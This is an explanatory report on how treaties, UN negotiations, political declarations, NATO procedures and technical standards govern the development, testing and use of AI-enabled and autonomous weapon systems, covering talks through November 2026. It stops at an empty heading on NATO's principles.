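# International standards for AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems: development, testing and use

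## What these weapons are and what a standard for them does

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Landmines are a simple, old example, since a footstep or a passing truck sets them off and nobody chooses the victim. Newer ones include shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and loitering munitions, which are drones with a built-in warhead that circle over an area until an operator or an onboard sensor finds a target. Diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva call the category lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and have discussed it since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons.

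No treaty yet regulates autonomous weapons as a class. UN talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, according to the Reuters story in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. For now, older treaties, ministry directives and engineering documents, all called "standards", govern these weapons. Each states what a weapon, or the people who build and use it, must achieve, so that someone other than the builder can check. An engineer can measure a weapon against a list of the vehicle types it may attack, but not against a general duty to spare civilians.

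### Three kinds of system

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an autonomous weapon, once switched on, uses sensors to measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signature. Software or a simpler trigger compares the readings with a general profile of a type of target. A match sets off the attack, so the user does not know in advance which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The Phalanx gun on many warships works this way in its automatic mode, finding, tracking and firing at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it.

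A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) points out that a fixed sequence of actions can also make a weapon autonomous. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

"AI-enabled weapon system" is a broader term that covers any weapon in which AI performs or supports some function, whether or not a person decides on each attack. The SMASH rifle sight, from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, for example, leaves that decision with a soldier. Image-recognition software picks out and tracks a possible target, such as a small drone. The soldier selects it and squeezes the trigger, and the sight delays the shot until it calculates that the bullet will hit.

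A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on, and it need not be part of a weapon. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person already marked as a target reaches a given place (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*).

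An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one will attack unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same error, a person still has to believe the output and act on it before anyone is harmed. Human review protects civilians only if the reviewer is willing to reject the output, and Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

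Some weapons change category with their operating mode. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the system selects a target and an operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. The US Congressional Research Service, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), raised another problem with classifying weapons by whether a human picks the target. A crew that launches a cruise missile at a suspected base does not pick the people inside, yet few would call the missile autonomous. The Service considered how narrowly people specify the target by place, time and description, and how much freedom of action the machine has in pursuing it. On that approach, people could write and test a standard for the Patriot in auto-fire mode against certain targets in a certain airspace, but a single standard for all uses of the Patriot makes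 little sense.

### The rules of war behind the standards

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the rule that parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank usually qualifies, while a hotel may qualify when troops are sleeping in it and stop qualifying when they leave. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not being used for military purposes.

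The proportionality rule applies once the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The law provides no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, which may differ a good deal from the final toll.

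Precautions are the practical steps that help put distinction and proportionality into effect. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods to minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians who may be affected unless circumstances do not permit it. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

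As the ICRC told the UN, the people who use a weapon system must fulfil these legal duties, and the system cannot do it for them. Autonomy makes this harder because they must judge strikes further in advance. A soldier who aims at a particular truck can judge that truck, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge, at that moment, every strike that might follow across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active.

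Some targets are much harder than others for an autonomous weapon to identify correctly. In the ICRC's examples, a weapon triggered by the sonar signature and shape of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one preparing to shoulder it may look much alike to a sensor. The ICRC wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. It argues that a rigorous reading of existing law already leads to many of these limits, though it concedes that states disagree about which ones.

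### Five things called standards

A military lawyer and a software engineer can both speak of "meeting the standard" and have in mind documents of very different force.

| Kind | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty rules | States, by negotiation | States that join, and through them their armed forces | The state answers under international law; courts can try individuals for war crimes |
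| Political commitments | Governments, at summits or UN meetings | Governments that endorse them, politically but not legally | Criticism and lost credibility |
| National directives | A defence ministry | The ministry's own officials and forces | Refusal of approval, or discipline |
| Military standards | Defence ministries and alliances such as NATO | Forces that adopt them, and suppliers whose contracts cite them | The customer can reject the product; allies' equipment may not work together |
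| Voluntary technical standards | Experts in standards bodies | Nobody, until a contract or a law adopts them | Loss of a certificate, if the standard has one |

According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. Those six countries must still follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, because these are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty.

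Criminal liability has a high threshold. Under Article 85 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, an attack on civilians is a grave breach, and so a war crime, if it is wilful and causes death or serious injury. For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker must also know that it will cause excessive civilian loss. These requirements are hard to apply to a commander who sincerely trusted faulty software.

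Political commitments, such as the US declaration of November 2023 on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, are quicker to agree and easier to abandon. On 4 September 2026, the CCW expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for an instrument on LAWS. These elements cannot yet be placed in the table. According to a United Nations transcript, the group agreed on them "without prejudging its nature", so they could end up in a treaty or in something weaker.

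A national directive can matter more day to day than any international agreement. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012. No statute governed the subject, so by 2016 the Congressional Research Service was describing the directive as de facto national policy. The department can also revise the directive, as it did in 2023.

Technical documents become binding mainly through contracts. A committee's guidance on software testing binds no one when it is published, but once a defence ministry writes it into a contract, a supplier who ignores it may not get paid. Even a weapon that meets every specification in its contract can be used in an unlawful attack, for example if someone sends it to the wrong place. The ICRC interprets the duty to take precautions as requiring more than a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism.

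### Verification, validation and the operating envelope

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it.

Suppose a specification requires a drone to recognise one model of missile launcher in 90 percent of daylight images. The drone recognises it in 95 percent of the test images, so it passes verification. A unit then takes the drone to a front where the enemy hides launchers under netting and farmers cover their harvesters with much the same netting. The drone still meets its specification, but it is useless to the unit and dangerous to the farmers, which validation should have caught.

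A system's operating envelope is the range of targets, places, times, weather and other conditions that its specification and testing cover. It matters for any machine, but more for AI, which Blanchard and Bruun describe as prone to fail in tasks or environments its designers did not have in mind. Darkness, bad weather or jamming may be enough to cause such a failure.

The envelope's limits on target type, area and duration give testers a finite set of conditions to cover and let a commander foresee what the weapon might strike, as the law requires. Outside the envelope, the commander has very little evidence of how the weapon will behave, and enemies use decoys and jamming to push it there. Partly for this reason, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

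### The life of a weapon, and the trouble with trained software

A weapon's life follows a fairly regular sequence. Officials set the requirements, including the targets, the limits and the role people will play. Lawyers carry out a weapons review to assess whether using the weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Engineers and military testers run the tests, and someone then has to judge whether the results are good enough. If they are, senior officials approve the weapon, commanders authorise its use and crews operate it. When something goes wrong, investigators try to reconstruct what happened. They can do so only if the system has traceability, meaning that its data, versions and outputs, and the human decisions around it, can be recovered afterwards.

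The stages of development, testing and use overlap. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, the duty of legal review begins with the study of a new weapon, well before the weapon is finished. A note on UNODA's page for the 2026 Geneva meetings places the specification of human-machine interaction, legal review and assurance within procurement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW expert group took the broadest view in 2023, affirming a duty to comply with IHL throughout the life cycle.

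Many of the standards for this sequence were originally developed for hardware. A factory, for example, makes thousands of artillery shells to the same drawing and tolerances, and testers fire a sample to infer how the rest will behave. A shell that works at 10 degrees and at 30 will almost certainly work at 20. Because the design stays the same for years, the approval can too.

Most of this does not apply to software trained on data. Nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a launcher from a harvester. The software learns the rule from thousands of example images, which largely define its behaviour as a drawing defines a shell, but give verifiers less to check against. Good results in two conditions are also weaker evidence of how it will perform in a third. Blanchard and Bruun describe failures that users can barely predict or perceive, sometimes until serious harm has occurred. More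 examples would help, but an article in Asia Times argues that data from armed conflict is hard to obtain and almost always insufficient for changing human situations.

Reviewers and testers have known about the problem for some time. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2016 that lawyers who were used to assessing things like explosive radius might need technical insight, or even simulations, to assess an autonomous system. The preface to Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume from about the same time, said that standard ways of verifying optical and other sensors were not yet fully established. One chapter recommended testing a system in simulations of its mission before deploying it.

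A software update can change what a weapon does while its casing, serial number and paperwork stay the same. Retraining on new images may improve recognition of one vehicle but worsen recognition of another, so testers can't assume that old results still hold. Freezing the software doesn't solve the problem, because an enemy can make an older version unsafe by changing camouflage.

According to the ICRC, a change to a weapon requires a new legal review if it affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. If a weapon continues to learn after activation and its behaviour can change in ways the user could not foresee, the ICRC considers it likely to be indiscriminate by nature. No armed force may lawfully use an indiscriminate weapon.

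## What states have agreed at the United Nations

In 2026 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and on the main elements of a future agreement about them. They have not agreed on whether that agreement should be a treaty. The convention's 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

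### From guiding principles to the Geneva elements

In 2013, the parties to the CCW asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch. The Fifth Review Conference set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to the *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW. By 2019, the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to these weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles do not define an autonomous weapon, and a defence ministry could endorse all 11 without changing much about how it buys or tests weapons.

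In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific job, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". "Instrument" is a deliberately vague word that covers anything from a treaty to a declaration. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as states commented. He later put the formal work at 30 days of meetings over three years, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. (The UN makes these transcripts with speech recognition, so single words may be off.)

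UNODA lists drafts dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, followed by the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The dates matter because the wording and paragraph numbers changed between drafts.

Delegates adopted the report on the evening of Friday 4 September, after the Chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report's central part, the Geneva elements, contains the definition and a restatement of the relevant law. It also includes measures on human judgement and control, reducing risk over a weapon's life, and responsibility.

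### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition is in paragraph 25, and the Chair insisted on calling it a "working characterization". Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, examines it in detail in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and considers it a mixed success.

It begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". A system can therefore include a radar or a computer as well as the munition. The draft of 5 June had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean necessary for the weapon to operate. In his example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it.

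The Chair told delegates on 31 August that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and only avoided terms that they understood differently. Sari doubts this. Engineers design a launcher to fire its missile, but a network of sensors and weapons can be much looser. One drone may spot a vehicle, a server may check the sighting and another drone may strike, and they may divide the work differently an hour later. All of them are "operating together". If Sari is right, it will not always be possible to list the parts of a weapon in advance, which would make it harder to test or approve.

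The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Before the adoption, the Chair read several understandings into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the definition does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to include such criteria but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition by describing a weapon's automatic mode as a backup. The Patriot air-defence system, which has an auto-fire mode, seems to fall within the definition even when its crew fires every missile manually.

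Sari is concerned about how much the word "capable" covers when components are only loosely networked. Read literally, the definition could make a sensor a component of an autonomous weapon because it might feed data to one. States might then have to conduct a legal review of the sensor under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, although it is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare in itself. He does not think this is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether the negotiators intended it. Decision-support software could raise the same problem. It stays outside the definition as long as a person decides on each attack, but it might become a component once someone connects it to a weapon that does not wait for that decision.

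The system must also be able to engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not include this condition in its main sentence. The Chair understood that any system with the lethal capability counts when someone uses it. On that reading, a drone that can kill is still a lethal autonomous weapon when someone uses it only to destroy an unstaffed radar. A machine that can only throw a net over other drones presumably falls outside the definition.

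The last condition is that all this happens "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Somebody always sets up an autonomous weapon, so it is difficult to decide how much setup counts as intervention. The Chair distinguished between choosing a category of target and choosing a specific group. If a crew sets a weapon to look for tanks and the weapon determines which tanks to attack, it is still autonomous. If the crew has itself identified a particular formation as the target, the weapon apparently falls outside the definition. This distinction works fairly well for the cruise missile that concerned the Congressional Research Service, because its crew chooses a particular base. It is harder to apply when the crew chooses a column of vehicles that drives off and other vehicles have taken its place by the time the weapon arrives.

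The group left the definition open to change. Turkey relied on this when it told the meeting it regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive.

### The prohibitions, and three small verbs

The December 2025 draft prohibited the use of LAWS that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, or that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. It also prohibited targeting civilians or civilian objects. Both rules restate older law. A third prohibition covered LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This prohibition came closest to an engineering requirement, because testers can at least gather evidence on whether a user can foresee what a weapon will do.

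That last prohibition was cut from the final text. Brazil complained afterwards that the text diluted the language on prohibitions and failed to recognise this one, which Brazil considers part of existing law. French diplomats still found "clear prohibitions" in the report, but the ICRC said that it mostly recalls general principles and rules of IHL. Whatever existing law prohibits remains prohibited, so the deletion does not make unpredictable weapons lawful. But if a state disputes what existing law requires, others can no longer point to an agreed sentence on the matter.

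What each provision in the Geneva elements requires depends on its verb. Several states rejected "shall" because it is treaty language. "Must" refers to a duty that states already have under other law, so a government that ignores it breaks that law. "Should" introduces a recommendation, which a government can ignore without breaking any law. The elements create no duties of their own. As the Portuguese delegate reminded colleagues on 3 September, they were not negotiating a treaty or developing new international law.

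Turkey stated on the record the narrowest reading of "must", that it binds each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that accepting the text did not mean accepting these provisions as settled customary law.

Changing "should" to "must" may achieve little for legal reviews. In December 2025, the reviews were on a list of things that states "should" do. By 4 September, Turkey was naming the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must". The change adds nothing for parties to the Protocol, because Article 36 already requires them to carry out the reviews, and Turkey says it adds nothing for Turkey either.

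The December draft also used different verbs for different topics. States "must" have effective ways to investigate incidents that may involve IHL violations, but only "should" train personnel in what a weapon can and can't do. The American delegate wanted the text to draw this kind of distinction carefully throughout, stating legal principles accurately and clearly framing everything else as something other than law.

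### What negotiators cut

On 3 September, the Chair circulated a revised draft that omitted the former paragraph 34, which Austria described as the paragraph on manufacturing and other issues. The corresponding paragraph in the December version required states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not be used in compliance with IHL, but allowed them to keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

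The Chair removed the paragraph that most directly addressed the work of manufacturers and exporters, which starts long before a commander activates a weapon. In the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal. Armenia also regretted the lack of any mention of the risk that buyers might divert such weapons to others.

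Switzerland and Brazil warned that day against further deletions, but more followed. At a preparatory meeting the next week, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, after three years of work on the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

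| Provision in an earlier draft | Where it stood | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer of LAWS that nobody could use lawfully | December 2025, "shall" | The Chair removed it on 3 September |
| No use of LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | December 2025, "prohibited" | Missing from the final text |
| Attacks on military objects only | December 2025, "should" | Gone before the July draft |
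| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without a person | December 2025, "should" | Missing from the final text |
| Review of significant modifications | December 2025, "should" | Missing from the final text |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | June and July 2026 | Missing from the final text |

Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba objected to the removal of the terms predictability, reliability and traceability from the rolling text. Brazil said every earlier version had contained them, but none of them appears in the draft of December 2025. Ireland pointed to them in the version of 5 June. In August the ICRC had urged states to keep them, along with the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate.

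This is probably the most serious loss for anyone writing a technical standard. A tester can measure how reliably a weapon recognises a type of target, and an investigator can check whether its logs are sufficient to reconstruct an attack. Without these requirements, the elements leave national ministries and standards bodies to decide whether to demand such properties. The ICRC called the lack of specific operational guidance "a missed opportunity", though "far from a dead end".

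Much remained in the report, including the need for control and human judgement, and measures against bias. Some of the missing provisions may return. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the topics that need more work. Germany had wanted more in the report but, on reflection, called the result excellent given how many ways the process could have failed.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

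The expert group had recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. The conference ran in Geneva from Monday 16 November until after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats told Reuters that they spent hours of the last night on a few words, as The News International reported.

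States gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. The group's first meetings are due in March and August 2027.

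The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now draft the instrument itself, not just its elements. Many states had wanted it to go further still and require negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. An unnamed diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

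The consensus rule still applies, so a government that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028. Opponents therefore risk little by joining the drafting, and supporters may make two years of concessions without getting a treaty. Any protocol would bind only the states that consent to it, as with the CCW's existing protocols, such as the one on blinding lasers.

### Who wants a treaty

Support for binding rules grew during the year. In August, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its membership. By the middle of the Review Conference, the campaign's count had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so the title overstates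 some states' commitment.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria fears that without a common text, each country will interpret the law in its own way and weaken it. New Zealand expects a treaty to create common obligations and standards. Mexico thinks another round of discussion would repeat earlier ones, since states already know which matters need rules.

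Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate said that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons could reduce the harm done by war. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own form of control. That would make an international standard very hard to write, because a state could meet it by declaring its own method good enough.

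The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. In September its delegate praised the definition and the work on human judgement, then asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings and with subgroups on particular legal and technical issues. The United States also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply IHL to these weapons. Such exchanges could inform a standard, though states could withhold their weakest practices.

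At the same meeting, China supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW under a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. India wanted enough time for further deliberation and warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research. Turkey said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Israel stressed that the September report did not prejudge anything.

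European governments differ. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belong to the group of seven. Switzerland also seeks a binding instrument but would accept one that combines legal and political commitments, and Norway favours a similar mix of prohibitions, regulations and guidelines. France was willing to negotiate an instrument but wanted agreement on a mandate first. Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without specifying its legal form. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that could attract broad support and did not mention a treaty.

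Singapore made the best case for waiting. Its delegate called a binding instrument the gold standard for many, but argued that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and operating LAWS stayed out. Those states are largely the ones reluctant to accept binding rules. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) described the United States and Russia as having the technology and hesitating to accept such rules.

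Waiting is also a problem, because armed forces keep buying and using these weapons. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider holding talks outside the CCW, so that no single government could block a text. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. South Africa wants a treaty on LAWS but advised against moving the talks, because competing forums could deepen the divisions.

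### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond existing law in two places. It proposed wording for both in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a response to the July draft.

The first addition would prohibit states from developing or using LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person in another way, such as by body heat or a face. A weapon that recognises tanks would remain permissible under this rule, even though it might kill the people inside them, because its profile represents a vehicle.

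The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to spare civilians and any soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Killing such soldiers could violate the ban on giving "no quarter", which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread. Armed groups or criminals might acquire them, and police might use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary.

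The second addition would restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", since any other object can stop being a lawful target as quickly as it became one. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. A weapon designed to find that type of bus can't detect from the bus's shape whether the soldiers have got off. The restriction would make LAWS much less likely to hit an object that has civilian protection at the time of impact.

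Both rules would be easier to check than a general duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, because a reviewer could read the list of target profiles and see whether it included people or buses. The rules would also burden some armies, because many opponents fight on foot or from pickup trucks, and against them a commander would need weapons for which a person chooses each target.

The December 2025 draft included a version of the second rule, worded with "should", but the adopted report includes neither addition. The ICRC presents the additions as strengthening the law where necessary, so a government that considers existing law sufficient can reject them without disputing what that law says. After the November decision, the ICRC said it regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

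### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block its resolutions, but they do not bind governments. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, in December 2023, with 152 states in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining. A year later, 166 states voted for resolution 79/62, with 3 against and 15 abstaining. That resolution also set up informal consultations in New York, which let states outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) take part.

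The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the third resolution, 80/57, in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia opposed all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two but voted against the third.

In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL. It also recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, and warned that autonomous weapons could make conflicts easier to start and could reach armed groups. A vote for such a broad text shows much less commitment than readiness to negotiate, which is what Stop Killer Robots counted in Geneva. This may explain why the majorities in New York are much larger.

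## Political declarations, NATO and technical standards bodies

Outside the Geneva talks, governments have signed looser political statements on military AI, and engineers have written technical documents. NATO has produced both. Most of this work covers military AI or autonomous machines in general, and very little deals only with weapons. Nobody has yet published an international standard that limits how often an autonomous weapon may misidentify a target.

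### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. It covers all military AI, including software that doesn't control a physical machine. Its ten measures set out what governments "should" do, and endorsing them is a political commitment with no legal force.

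The measures on purpose and testing are the most useful to testers. Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and states should test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life. In effect, a ministry has to write down an operating envelope, such as finding armoured vehicles in open country. If the software keeps learning, states should monitor whether critical safety features have degraded. They should also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. People who use or approve these systems should be trained to guard against automation bias.

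The declaration sets no figures or deadlines, and it leaves each state to check its own compliance. A system's data sources and documentation should be open to audit, but only by the country's own "relevant defense personnel". Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" on how they apply the measures, but each decides what is appropriate. The introduction mentions a responsible human chain of command, but none of the ten measures requires a person to approve an attack or rules out any kind of weapon. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus, not a treaty or a detailed framework for regulation.

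The first list of endorsers had 31 countries, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*. The total reached 47 later that November, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea had joined, but China had not, the South China Morning Post noted. Russia was also missing from the first list, as were Israel and Ukraine, both at war at the time. By late 2024 the State Department's list had grown to 58 countries, still without China or Russia.

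### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies, academics and civil society groups attend alongside governments. Each summit has produced a document for states to endorse, again without legal force. More than 50 countries endorsed the "Call to Action" at the 2023 summit in The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS.

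Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed its "Pathways to Action" on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 signatories.

The United States had endorsed the first two documents and China the first, but neither endorsed the third. Russia, India, Israel, Poland and the three Baltic states are also missing from Spain's list. The list does include 24 of NATO's 32 members, among them Turkey, as well as Pakistan and Ukraine. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate over joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026). RSIS also blames the loss of momentum caused by the summit's delay from 2025. It rejects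 some observers' view that parallel UN resolutions drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those resolutions too.

The organisers wanted the A Coruña text to put the earlier principles into practice. REAIM (2026) invites states and companies to write testing requirements into procurement and to limit each system to the uses for which it has been tested and validated. It also calls for legal reviews, certification "where appropriate", and audit trails that cover a system's whole life and include incident reports. By endorsing it, dozens of states supported traceability seven months before negotiators in Geneva cut the term from the CCW text.

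The wording is weak, though. States should "promote" testing and "consider" risk assessments before deployment, so a government could claim to have considered an assessment without carrying one out. The endorsers also acknowledged that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, a problem that stronger wording would not solve.

An expert commission set up under REAIM made five core recommendations, but RSIS finds only two of them in the outcome document of the third REAIM summit. States left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The summit ended with no sign of a fourth. If there is one, RSIS suggests that governments work on concrete ways to apply the three existing outcome documents instead of drafting another.

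### How NATO makes a standard

NATO has spent decades turning agreements between governments into technical standards. The best known is probably the one for the 7.62 mm rifle cartridge, which lets allied soldiers use each other's ammunition.

NATO's main standardisation instrument is the standardisation agreement, or STANAG, in which allies agree to implement a standard so that their forces can work together. The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) sets out the procedure, which can start with a decision by NATO's leaders or a proposal from any interested party. If a navy proposes a single message format for underwater drones, for example, NATO staff ask the allies whether they need it and have the people to develop it. If they do, a working group looks for a suitable standard from outside NATO.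 If it finds none, it tries to modify an existing NATO standard, then to develop one jointly with a civilian body, and writes a new standard only if those attempts fail.

Allies then study the draft and reply. They can ratify it, with or without reservations, and implement it now or later. They can also refuse to ratify it or decline to take part. The responsible committee sets the required level of support beforehand. If the replies meet that level and nobody has objected, allies have a final ten working days to object. If none does, the Office issues the standard.

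A NATO standardization agreement (STANAG) is much looser than a treaty, although allies "ratify" it. An ally can change its ratification reply at any time, and it has to comply only "to the maximum extent possible". If an ally is slow to implement an important standard, NATO's committees can encourage it to move faster.

Autonomous weapons are hard to fit into this system because a STANAG has to meet an interoperability requirement. For useful practices unrelated to interoperability, NATO issues a standardisation recommendation (STANREC), which no ally has to follow. A message format for drones qualifies for a STANAG. A rule on how reliably a drone must tell a tank from a tractor would protect civilians but do little to make two allies' equipment work together, so it might well become a STANREC. A rule on recognising friendly vehicles would be easier to justify as a STANAG, since allies can't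 fight side by side if their weapons attack each other's vehicles.

NATO's published agreements on uncrewed systems concentrate on connecting equipment. The stated purpose of *STANAG 4586* (2017) is to help allies share uncrewed aircraft and the information they collect. STANAG 4817 provides common interfaces for giving tasks to uncrewed boats and submarines and for receiving their reports. It was still awaiting ratification in October 2025, according to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025), though a NATO task force had already used its protocols in the Baltic to pass positions and contacts from sea drones into a shared picture. Compliance with such a standard does not ensure that an armed vessel attacks the right ship.

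### NATO's principles, autonomy plan and unfinished certificate

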